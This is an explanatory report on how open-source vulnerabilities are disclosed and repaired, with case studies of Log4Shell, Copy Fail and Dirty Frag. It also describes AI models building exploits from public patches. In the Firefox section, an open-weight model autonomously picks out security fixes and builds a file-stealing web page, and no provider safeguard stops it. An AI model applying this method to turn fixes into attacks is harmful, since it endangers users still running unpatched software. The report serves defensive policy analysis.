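# Open-source maintainers and access to frontier AI for repairing vulnerabilities

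## How open-source software is written, used and repaired

Open-source software is software that its developers publish as readable source code, under a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. The Linux kernel and millions of small libraries that programmers use to read a file format, compress data or open a network connection are open source. Almost all commercial software depends on it. Black Duck, a company that audits code, found open source in 98% of the 947 codebases it examined across 17 industries, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source.

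Some mistakes in this code let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. The project's maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and release new versions, are responsible for repairing them. Many work alone and unpaid. Since late 2025, AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, but the companies that build the strongest models restrict their use for security work. AI companies and open-source foundations have therefore had to work out how to get the models, or their results, to the people who can repair the code.

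### What a licence permits

A licence usually counts as open source if it meets the ten conditions in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). It must let anyone sell the software or give it away as part of a larger product, without requiring a royalty. It must also allow modified versions and must not exclude any person, group or field of work. Anyone who receives a copy gets these rights automatically, without signing anything.

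That last condition has a large effect on security. Since users sign nothing, the author has no contract with them and no customer list. A copy can go from the author's site to a package registry (a public store that programmers' tools fetch libraries from), then into a company's product and on to its customers, without the author knowing. Registries count downloads, but one download may end up in a million devices.

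Open-source licences also offer the software "as is", without warranty. Thomas Depierre, a maintainer, summarised that clause as "If you use this, I owe you nothing." In *I am not a supplier* (2022), he objected to the phrase "software supply chain" because a supplier has a business relationship with the buyer and a volunteer has none. David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation makes the same distinction between a source, which is anywhere code comes from, and a vendor, who has a contract and gets paid. He adds that many organisations with no contract still demand endless free help.

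Upstream is the project where code originates, and downstream is everyone who packages, embeds or runs it. A dependency is software that other software needs in order to work, and it is transitive when it arrives through another dependency. For example, a web shop's programmers might choose a library for making invoices, which needs a library for reading images, which needs one for decompressing data. The programmers may not know that the decompression library exists.

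According to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026), which draws on Black Duck's audits, the average commercial codebase now has well over a thousand components, many of them brought in by other components. More than nine in ten codebases had components that were years out of date or showed no recent development. The mean number of known vulnerabilities per codebase rose from 280 to 581 in a year. The median also rose, but the mean overstates the change for a typical application. A few codebases with tens of thousands of findings pull it up, and the Linux kernel team began publicly recording thousands more flaws in 2024.

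### Who does the work, and who decides

Nobody has a complete list of open-source projects. The largest public index, ecosyste.ms, covers 12.1 million packages and 1.9 million maintainers. The blog Open Source Security (2025) examined an earlier version of the index, which had 11.8 million projects, and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer. The index had no maintainer count for another 4 million. Roughly nine in ten of the projects with a known count therefore have only one maintainer.

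Many projects with a single maintainer are widely used. According to the blog, about half of the roughly 13,000 packages downloaded more than a million times in a month from npm, the JavaScript registry, had one maintainer. Shared maintenance was the norm only above a billion downloads, where nine in ten packages had more than one maintainer. About 900,000 people maintain npm's four million single-maintainer projects, and many of them look after several.

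The Linux kernel is at the other extreme. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 2,141 developers and 227 known employers behind one release. Intel's employees wrote 11.1% of the changes, and people working for no employer wrote 3.9%. For another 9.8%, Corbet could not tell whether the writer had an employer. A maintainer must accept and sign off a change before it enters the kernel, and the ranking of employers by sign-offs is different. Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes but gave 11.8% of the sign-offs on other people's work.

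Projects that belong to a foundation fall between the lone volunteer and the kernel. At the Apache Software Foundation, a committee for each project votes on its releases and on new committers, the people who may change the code directly. The foundation's board handles legal and corporate matters, while each project controls how its own software is developed. Foundations' incomes differ greatly. According to Zorz, the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and Apache $2.4 million.

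The best-known figures on pay come from Tidelift, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it pays maintainers on behalf of corporate users. Of the more than 400 maintainers who replied to its 2024 survey, 60% were unpaid, 24% earned some of their income from maintenance and 12% earned most or all of it from maintenance. Grams (2024) reported in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reported that 70% of paid maintainers provided fixes and recommendations for vulnerabilities, compared with 54% of unpaid ones. Pay did not necessarily cause these differences, since larger projects may attract both income and helpers, as Grams concedes.

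The 2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, based on 501 respondents who gave $1.7 billion between them. But 86% of the total was employees' time, according to TechRadar's *Open source software is now a multi-billion dollar industry*, and companies decide which projects their employees work on. Funding for security is far smaller. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project whose backers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has a little over $7 million a year for all of open source.

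Money is also harder to turn into repair work than it looks. *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well* (Depierre, 2026) describes an engineer who has a family and needs about $5,000 a month after tax. Most hobbyists' packages don't need forty hours of work a week, so a full-time salary is hard to justify, and part-time software jobs are very rare. To accept a six-month grant, the engineer would have to quit their job and then spend those six months looking for the next one. Depierre says his figures are rough, but they help explain why so many maintainers remain hobbyists despite donations.

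No one can order a project to fix anything. A company that depends on a library can ask for a repair, offer money, submit its own repair, or fork the project, which means copying the code and maintaining the copy itself. For example, Apple, Google and Microsoft all use libxml2, a library that reads the document format XML, in their products. Its unpaid maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, was spending several hours a week on security reports, and the project had received about $11,000 in donations, $10,000 of it from Google. In May 2025 he announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug, publishing each report on arrival and fixing the flaw when somebody had time. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports that another developer, Michael Catanzaro, objected because he feared that attackers would use the published flaws. Catanzaro agreed that wealthy companies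 should supply maintainers. Wellnhofer said that he would gladly train some, but that there were no candidates.

Volunteers have since taken over maintaining libxml2, on much the same terms. In a mailing-list thread titled *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, Iván Chavero asked users not to press developers for a security fix, "because that won't work", and invited anyone who needed one to send a patch.

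### One flaw, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed file can crash a library like libxml2, and suspects that a more carefully crafted file could run an attacker's code. She may have found the flaw by reading the source code, using a fuzzer (a program that feeds another program random input until it breaks), or asking an AI model. She has to tell the maintainer privately, because a public report would reveal the flaw to attackers before any defence existed.

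People who find a flaw customarily follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish the flaw after a fix or a deadline. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body, recommends this to researchers in *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*. Its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to prepare by naming a team and a private address for reports. GitHub, which hosts the code of a large share of open-source projects, offers projects a free private reporting form, described in its *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*.

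The maintainer then triages the report, checking whether it describes a real flaw, how serious the flaw is and whether it is already known. This includes trying to reproduce the crash. A proof of concept, here the malformed file, saves time, but it would be just as useful to an attacker if it leaked. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours for each report. At that rate, the 181 reports that the seven volunteers of the data-transfer tool curl received in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off*, 2026) would take about 180 to 1,450 hours. Some reports are duplicates, because several people now run the same AI tools on the same code and find the same flaw within days of one another.

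If the flaw is real, the maintainer writes a fix in a private copy of the code. The fix has to remove the flaw without breaking the programs that rely on the library, and a good one comes with a test that will fail if the flaw returns. Meanwhile, the flaw may be under embargo, which means that only a small group knows about it and the fix before publication. This group often includes the makers of Linux distributions, who package thousands of projects for their users and want their own updates ready on the day of publication.

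Some of them will need a backport, a fix rewritten for an older version that is still in use. Backports can accumulate unnoticed. A reader called comex, commenting on Brockmeier's article, compared Apple's published copy of libxml2 with the three-year-old version it was based on. The differences came to 448 kilobytes. Many appeared to be backports, and most were unexplained. The version number on such a copy does not show which flaws it still has.

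Then the maintainer releases a new version. The flaw gets a CVE, a public identifier used to track a known vulnerability across products. Only certain organisations may assign CVEs, and people sometimes ask the wrong one. For example, a researcher asked Wellnhofer for a CVE although neither libxml2 nor its parent project, GNOME, could issue one. An advisory accompanies the CVE, giving short notice of which versions have the flaw, how severe it is and which version repairs it. GitHub's Dependabot service can then alert projects that list the library among their dependencies.

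After a maintainer finishes a fix and makes it public, users' systems remain vulnerable until it is installed, and anyone, including attackers, can study it. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in public code and its installation on the systems that need it. Transitive dependencies lengthen this gap because each component in the chain may have to adopt the fix and publish a new release before the next can do the same.

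### Access, findings and fixes

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find, exploit or repair software vulnerabilities with little human help. Because attackers can use these abilities as well as defenders, developers withhold the strongest of these models, or their security functions, from the general public. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic's Project Glasswing opened one to chosen organisations. The alternative to a closed list is vetted access, in which users can work with a less restricted model after checks on their identity and the work they plan to do. Such checks suit a bank with a security department much better than a maintainer, who may be a hobbyist with no employer to vouch for the work, no verified name and no country recorded in the registry. There is reason for caution, since in 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in the compression library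 xz after winning a maintainer's trust over years. But the checks also exclude many people who could repair the code. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), the head of the Linux Foundation, complained that advanced security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and Aniszczyk and colleagues write that most upstream developers lack access to the new ones. The restrictions may not hold attackers back for long, either. In a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarised by Zorz, six authors doubt that restricting access will help while general-purpose models keep improving.

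"Getting AI to maintainers" can mean three different things, and each leaves the maintainer with different work.

- **Access** is use of the model itself. The maintainer knows the code and can ask about the parts that worry her, keep the results private and test a repair before release. She also has to pass the checks, learn the tool, find the hours and, unless somebody else pays, cover the bill.
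- **Findings** are flaws that someone else found with the model. She needs no account and no vetting, but every finding needs triage and then a fix, so a large batch can leave her worse off than before. Whoever did the search also holds a list of holes that nobody has closed yet.
- **Fixes** are finished repairs, ideally with a test and a proof of concept. They save the most labour. She must still read each one, because a patch can be wrong or break something else, and she will have to live with the code afterwards.

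Aniszczyk and colleagues write that "fixes are more important than findings." Some organisations propose a clearing house, a body that collects vulnerability findings from many parties, removes duplicates and distributes fixes. This could spare maintainers repeated reports of the same bug, but they would still have to release the repaired version themselves. If a project cannot or will not take a fix, downstream companies can apply it to their own copies. Aniszczyk and colleagues expect more companies to do so as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for manufacturers to report and repair flaws. Each company then has a fork to maintain, and users have to work out which version contains the repair.

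## Log4Shell: how a fix reaches the systems that need it

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events such as logins and errors. The flaw became public in December 2021. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a first fix about two weeks after they learned of it. Most of the delay in fixing affected systems came after that release, and in late 2026 developers were still downloading vulnerable versions millions of times a month.

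### From private report to public fix

Log4j can replace a placeholder in a log entry with a value, such as the current user's name. In 2013 the maintainers accepted a contributor's patch that added a placeholder for JNDI, a Java interface that can fetch objects, including runnable code, from another computer. Log4j inserted the message into the log entry before replacing the placeholders, so it also processed placeholders that strangers had typed. An attacker only had to enter a JNDI placeholder wherever a program would log it, such as a username field or a Minecraft chat, and the program would download and run the attacker's code. Karwasz's *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?* dates the first report of this behaviour to 2014, when the team classified it as a feature and added a setting to disable it. Karwasz joined the project after the crisis and now leads Apache's logging work.

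The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, reconstructed the repair in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba emailed Apache a report of the flaw with a proof of concept. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many people used the library. The developers posted proposed fixes in public on 29 and 30 November, merged the repair on 5 December and tagged a release candidate the next day. On 9 December the engineer warned them that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and reports of attacks appeared on Twitter. Apache brought the release forward and had published version 2.15.0 by 10 December.

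By Karwasz's count, writing and merging the patch took eleven of the fifteen days. The patch was publicly visible for nine days, which gave attackers time to work out the flaw from it. The maintainers found a problem in their first release candidate and approved a second after a vote that lasted seven hours instead of the usual 72.

Version 2.15.0 was an incomplete fix. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* told users to move to 2.16.0, which came out on 13 December. By 28 December there had been two more releases, each for another flaw. Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, said in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that several of the later fixes were unrelated to Log4Shell. Many people were suddenly reading the code, and they found other problems. An organisation that kept up with every release had to update four times in under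 three weeks.

A small group of unpaid programmers did this work, according to Bloomberg's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw*. One of them, Gary Gregory, worked full-time as an engineer elsewhere. According to Karwasz in *Lessons from Log4Shell*, only a handful of people understood the release process, which ran on maintainers' own machines and took hours. If a test failed late, the maintainers had to start over. "Some of us stopped sleeping," Grobmeier recalled in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*. The project has since automated most of the process, but two active maintainers still do most of the work.

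The Board thought that an experienced security reviewer could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers didn't have one. It added that if someone had found the flaw earlier, but after its release, everyone else would still have had to update their systems, because thousands of other programs already contained the library.

### From Maven Central to the customer

Apache had no list of Log4j's users, for the reasons that apply to any open-source licence. It could publish the fix and announce it, and then other people had to act in turn:

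1. The maintainers release a new version upstream.
2. The new version goes to Maven Central, the main public registry for Java. The old versions stay there too, since programs that ask for them by number would otherwise stop building.
3. The maintainers of a library that uses Log4j switch to the new version, test their library and publish their own release. If another library uses theirs, its maintainers then do the same.
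4. A company that builds one of these libraries into a product finds out that the product is affected, replaces the component, tests the result and ships an update.
5. The customer installs the update, often after more testing.

Google (2021) counted the Maven Central packages affected by the flaw. Its first count, on 16 December, was 35,863 packages, or more than 8% of the registry, but this included packages that used only a companion library that proved to be safe. The corrected count was just over 17,000, or about 4%, which is still far more than the median security advisory for Maven Central, which affects less than 0.1% of packages.

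Most of the affected packages depended on Log4j indirectly, through other packages. In Google's first count, only about 7,000 listed it (or the companion library) as a direct dependency. For more than 80%, the vulnerable code was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies, usually five levels and sometimes nine.

By 19 December, 25% of the packages in the corrected count had a fixed version available, though their users might still have been running the old one. Google called the early response a "mammoth effort", and it was fast for open source. Google also looked at earlier critical flaws in Java packages and found that only 48% of the affected packages had ever received a fix.

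One reason is that Java developers usually pin their dependencies, naming one exact version of each. A project keeps using its old version of Log4j until somebody edits that number. JavaScript developers more often specify a range, such as any version from 2.1 up to 3.0, and the next build picks up the newest release in that range.

Java's build tool uses the version of a library that is named nearest the top of the dependency tree. A company can therefore name the fixed Log4j in its own product and override an old version five levels down, without waiting for the libraries in between to update. But it has to know that Log4j is there, and the libraries' maintainers may never have tested the resulting combination.

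### Copies outside the chain

Developers cannot update some copies of Log4j by changing a version number. Java programmers often pack a library's compiled files into their own, sometimes under a different name, and a scanner that looks for a file called Log4j will miss them. The Board named these embedded copies as one of the main reasons the flaw was hard to locate. Grobmeier later worked with ScanCode, a code-scanning project, to find Log4j hidden in other people's software. During the emergency, some security engineers opened the packed files and deleted the component that contained the vulnerable code. This required no new release, but it fixed only the copies they had found.

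Fixes also reach systems through Linux distributions. In a stable release, a distribution such as Debian usually keeps an old version of a package and backports the security repair to it. One update can then protect every program that shares the package. However, Java applications commonly include their own copy of each library, and updating the distribution's package does not fix those copies. Because the package keeps its old version number, scanners may also report a flaw that the distribution has already repaired.

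Routers, cameras and industrial equipment are the hardest systems for a fix to reach. The manufacturer has to build new firmware and the owner has to install it. If either fails to do so, the flaw remains for as long as the device is in use. Nobody knows how many of these devices contain Log4j. The Board warned that its review had not reached every sector, and that makers of medical devices and home networking equipment might have had a different experience.

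### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital runs an accounting product. The product contains an invoicing library, which uses a reporting library, which uses Log4j. In the table, the fifteen-day delay for the upstream fix is Log4j's real figure from 2021, and the other delays are invented.

| Step | Delay in days | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j's maintainers write and release the fix | 15 | 15 |
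| The reporting library adopts it and publishes a release | 20 | 35 |
| The invoicing library does the same | 30 | 65 |
| The company tests and ships its product | 45 | 110 |
| The hospital installs the update | 60 | 170 |

If an AI model helped the maintainers finish the patch in one day instead of eleven, the release would come out on day 5 and the hospital would be safe on day 160, so the total time would fall by only 6%. The patch gap would not shrink, because in both cases the hospital runs vulnerable software for 155 days after the fixed version comes out.

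Changes further down the chain save much more time. If the company itself overrides the Log4j version, it doesn't have to wait for either library to update, and the hospital is safe on day 120. If the hospital installs updates within ten days instead of sixty, that also saves fifty days.

Karwasz's plans for Log4j fit this pattern. He wants to cut the time from report to release from fifteen days to seven, and he wants a fifth of users to get the fix even earlier by automatically testing release candidates. But he expects half of users to have downloaded a fixed version after thirty days, the same share as in 2021.

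A fix is easier to deploy when one company controls every copy of its software. A firm that runs a website on its own servers knows where every copy is, decides when to update it and can check that the update worked. Fortune (2021) reported in the first days of the crisis that most cloud providers could update their web servers easily, but that Log4j was also embedded in third-party programs that often only their owners could update. If a firm that runs its own servers uses Log4j directly and needs five days for testing, it is safe on day 20. The faster patch would make it safe on day 10, though it would barely help the hospital.

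Microsoft, which owns Minecraft, issued an update for players. But many players run their own servers, and Microsoft could only urge them to install the patch, as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

### What inventories and update tools can do

In December 2021 many companies could not tell whether they used Log4j. Colleagues phoned Grobmeier to ask whether they were affected. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, according to the Board.

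One aid is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists everything a program is built from in a format that other programs can read. A company with accurate SBOMs for its products can search those lists for Log4j instead of opening every program. This helps only with the first part of step 4. Nalley (2022), Apache's president, made the same point in *Foundation Statement at 8 February 2022 Senate Committee hearing on Homeland Security*, saying that SBOMs speed up identification but that updating quickly remains a significant hurdle.

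The lists can also be wrong. Log4j's maintainers now publish one with each release, but Karwasz calls the dependency versions in it "just a suggestion", because whoever builds the final product may end up with different ones. And when developers download components outside the company's normal channels, the inventory no longer matches what actually runs, as Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out. (Sonatype operates Maven Central and sells tools for managing dependencies.)

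Even an accurate list does not show whether a product uses the vulnerable part of a library. Apache's logging team is working on tools, partly based on AI, that trace the code to check this and publish the answer in a standard format. If the tools work well, companies could skip some urgent updates.

Automatic update tools can reduce the waiting in steps 3 and 4. GitHub's Dependabot, for instance, can raise an alert and propose the update. Log4j's maintainers accept its proposals automatically if their tests pass. How safe this is depends on how thorough the tests are, and many teams do not trust theirs enough to do it. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security, whose most common reasons for postponing a fix were the risk of breaking something (28%) and lack of time (22%). Abby Kearns, who wrote the article,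 runs one of the survey's sponsors. The chains may also be getting longer, since 60% of respondents said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside dependencies in their software.

There is also a security reason not to install every new release immediately. A project that does gets fixes early, but it may also install a malicious release before anyone has noticed it. In 2025, self-replicating malware added more than 171,000 malicious packages to npm within a few months, according to Sonatype.

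Some updates require a programmer to change the software that uses the updated library. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) gives the example of commons-lang, a set of general-purpose Java functions. In July 2025 its maintainers fixed a flaw in version 3, but programs written for version 2 need extensive changes before they can use it. In the following months, 99.88% of the downloads that Sonatype counted were still of the vulnerable version 2.6. Log4j had a similar problem in 2021, when many users still had Log4j 1, which its maintainers had stopped supporting in 2015. Even after a developer's code is updated, the tool that edited it cannot install the finished product on a customer's server, such as a hospital's.

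### Vulnerable copies in 2026

Upgrading from a vulnerable version of Log4j 2 to a fixed one is comparatively easy. Sonatype describes the upgrade as well understood and non-breaking, and few flaws have had as much publicity. Yet the share of downloads that are vulnerable has fallen slowly. A year after the disclosure it was about one in four, according to Cloud Wars, which cited Maven Central's data. In 2025 it was 13%, or more than 42 million downloads. In December 2026, *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a share of about 10%.

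Among the ten countries with the most developers, the vulnerable share in 2025 ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 28% in China and 29% in India. Sonatype blames old habits more than ignorance of the flaw. It says developers copy build files from one project to the next with the old version number still in them, or get Log4j through another library that nobody feels responsible for.

These figures don't show how many systems are vulnerable. One build server may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a product installed in 2021 and never updated adds nothing to the count. There is no good count of installed copies. The Board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found, somewhat to its surprise, that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had feared, although few organisations collected data on exploitation.

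Attackers still find such copies. *BO Team Used Log4Shell to Breach a Russian Developer* (Reyes, November 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers used Log4Shell against an unpatched copy of vCenter, a commercial product for managing virtual servers, and compromised the server that a Russian software company uses to sign its code. Customers use these signatures to check that an update is genuine.

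## Attacks built from published fixes

The attackers in the vCenter case used a flaw that had been public for years. An attacker can also start much earlier, from the fix itself, because open-source maintainers usually repair code in public. A commit, or recorded change to the source, shows which lines the maintainer removed and what replaced them. If the new lines check the length of an input, the old ones probably didn't, and the versions people are running still contain the old code.

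Some maintainers hide what a fix is for because they know attackers can build attacks from it. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before the new version ships and describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Linux kernel developers also keep their commit descriptions short. These practices used to offer fair protection, because an attacker had to pick the important change out of many harmless ones and then work out how to turn it into a working attack.

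Few people had the skill to build an attack from a published fix, but AI models now have it. Anthropic gave its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built eight working exploits without help. It built another eight from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret. So closing a project's source would not hide its fixes for long. But attackers can't study a Windows patch until Microsoft ships it, while a commit to an open project is often public before there is a release for users to install.

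### Embargoes and the distribution lists

Openwall, a security project, runs two private mailing lists that distributions use to prepare their packages during an embargo. The Linux list had 21 members in 2025, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft, and the other list adds FreeBSD and three more systems. Someone who finds a flaw writes to a list and proposes a publication date. The members then test the fix, build their packages and release them when the flaw becomes public.

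Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules. An embargo can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Members may tell only colleagues who need to know and may not quietly ship the fix to customers early. To join, a distribution needs at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication, and someone the community already trusts must vouch for its representative.

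Openwall normally rejects reports of flaws whose fixes are already in public code, because it considers those flaws public too. It makes an exception for the Linux kernel. A person who finds a kernel flaw must tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before writing to the distributions. By then the fix may be public, in which case the embargo covers only the fact that the fix repairs a serious flaw.

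This kind of secrecy depends on many people. If each of 21 members had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking a given flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be 19%. Secrecy also depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, and such rediscovery used to be unlikely. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year, or about 0.2% in 14 days if spread evenly.

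Several people who handle vulnerability reports no longer believe that others are unlikely to find the same flaw. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to the public oss-security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported with an AI model's help, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) that he was increasingly doing so already.

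A long embargo can fail just before the fix is released, as happened with PHP, the language in which WordPress and many other websites are written. The security company Wiz used AI models to find a flaw that let strangers run code on such sites, and reported its findings to PHP's security team on 24 August 2026. The team acknowledged them four weeks later and released repaired versions on 21 October, 58 days after the report, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). Willison also reported that exploits began circulating the night before the release because of a leak in the disclosure process. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, as people with AI tools audit the same foundational code.

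### Copy Fail: who knew what, and when

Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator. It affected most distributions released since 2017. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it, partly with the company's AI scanning tool, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. The main dates in the table come from InfoQ (2026) and messages on oss-security.

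| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could tell that the flaw was serious |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel security team, with a working exploit | Theori and the security team |
| 27 March | A message on a public kernel list mentions "page-cache exposure" | Also an expert who read that message closely |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main kernel source | Also anyone able to work it out from the change |
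| 22 April | The flaw gets a CVE | No change |
| 25 April | The kernel's CVE team scores it 7.8 out of 10 | No change |
| 29 April | Theori discloses the flaw, and an exploit is public within a day | Everyone |

The fix had been public for 28 days when Theori disclosed the flaw, but most distributions weren't ready. Part of the reason was that the kernel developers had not backported the fix to any series before 6.18, as Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, pointed out that evening in *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). The fix was in kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0, so distributions on an older series had to prepare their own backports while the exploit was in circulation.

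Arch Linux and Fedora, which use recent kernels, were among the first to offer patches or mitigations, according to *Severe Linux Copy Fail security flaw uncovered using AI scanning help* (Bonifield, 2026). InfoQ reported that the major distributions began shipping fixes over the following days, and FOSS Force's *Is It Panic Time?* (2026) noted soon after the disclosure that some had not yet released anything. Ubuntu's update disabled the vulnerable part of the kernel, according to the forum thread *Cve-2026-31431*. The usual way of disabling it did not work on several common enterprise distributions, where it is permanently built in.

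Attackers moved faster than some of these vendors. A notice from UCLA (2026) mentioned reports of attacks on 30 April, the day after disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May and gave federal agencies until 15 May to patch. Microsoft planned to ship its fix on 12 May for the version of Linux that runs inside Windows, according to Borecraft (2026).

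Nobody had warned the distributions privately. Theori told only the kernel security team, and its co-founder Brian Pak said the company had since learned that such details "don't automatically get forwarded downstream". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, at first wondered why people had ignored the score of 7.8. Solar Designer (2026), the pseudonymous founder of Openwall, found in *CVE-2026-31431* that the kernel's CVE team had scored 168 flaws that same Saturday, all between 7.1 and 9.8, so a distribution had no reason to pick this one out.

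Solar Designer asked for distributions to get a direct warning about a week before any similar disclosure. Greg Kroah-Hartman refused. In *CVE-2026-31431* (Greg KH, 2026), he said that legal and government agencies accept how the team works only if it gives nobody advance notice, since otherwise it would "have to tell everyone about everything". For decades he has advised users to run the latest release. He also said that the CVE team could not have known that an exploit was about to appear. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, objected that the security team had held a working exploit since March.

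Theori could have written to the distributions' mailing list itself, but the kernel's instructions discourage this. Kroah-Hartman confirmed in a message archived by Openwall (2026) that this is deliberate, because contacting the list "only causes more problems than it is worth". In March, the security company Qualys had announced that it would stop notifying the list about kernel flaws. Qualys said the list had been clearly useful, since members had tested its patches and prepared updates in advance, but that the list's rules and the kernel's had become too hard to reconcile.

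In this case secrecy did the distributions more harm than good. For four weeks they did not know how serious the flaw was, when they could have been preparing packages, while any attacker able to interpret the commit could have started building an attack. A week's notice through the list would have let the distributions release their packages on 29 April.

The next embargo did include the distributions, and it also failed. Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes for Copy Fail were insufficient and publicly shared a patch the same day, but told only a closed group what it was for. This is standard practice in parts of the kernel, according to a post on bubbles.town. The embargo on this flaw, known as Dirty Frag, was to run until 12 May, but on 7 May a developer called Trevor, who didn't know about the embargo, published an exploit derived from the public commit. "Anyone can read code commits," Trevor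 told iTnews in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Kim then had to disclose the flaw before full patches were ready. In oss-sec's *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James thanked the developer for making clear that nobody on the list had leaked anything, and added that the case showed how quickly people now get from a fix to an exploit.

### Firefox and a model anyone can download

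Trevor was skilled enough to recognise what the commit meant. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could rely on a model to do this. The test used GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

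For each test, the researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the public information available on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then it worked alone. It had to decide which commits repaired security flaws, choose among them and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor doing anything more than opening the page.

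GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome also cost around $100,000 in total but produced no working attack.

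The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. An attacker would have to pay some of that too, but only once.

In the attacks on the most recent versions, published fixes alone were not enough to steal the file. The flaw learned from a fix gave GLM 5.3 a foothold inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model got past them with a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, which should make the next attack harder. The study is therefore good evidence that a cheap, public model can find the important fix among many and start an attack from it, but weaker evidence that every such fix leads to a stolen file.

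Mozilla is also better placed than most open-source projects to get fixes to users quickly. It writes the fix, builds the browser and sends out the update itself, and it now releases updates every week. Even so, a fix that enters the public code just after one release can wait most of a week for the next, and GLM 5.3 needed at most two days to build an attack. After a Java library released a fix, the projects that use the library would still have to include it in their own releases.

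Public records do not yet show attacks speeding up. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of these records and found that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably. That measure may miss attacks like the one Epoch AI built, which would come before disclosure. The records also include only attacks that somebody noticed.

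### Fixes that never reached a release

Firefox users get the fix within days or weeks, but users of other projects may wait indefinitely. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched for flaws that maintainers had fixed in a project's main branch (the copy of the code where development happens) but not in its latest release. He calls these backport gaps. Users who install every update remain vulnerable, while attackers can read the fix in the main branch.

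Finding the missing backports took little ingenuity. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi explains that the commit containing a fix often named its GitHub security advisory, which led him to the most severe cases. The maintainers therefore generally knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Nisimi blames the way they carry fixes over to releases. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so much of the work is manual, and small teams put their time into features. Some had set up a label to trigger automatic backports but never applied it, or the automation did not work properly.

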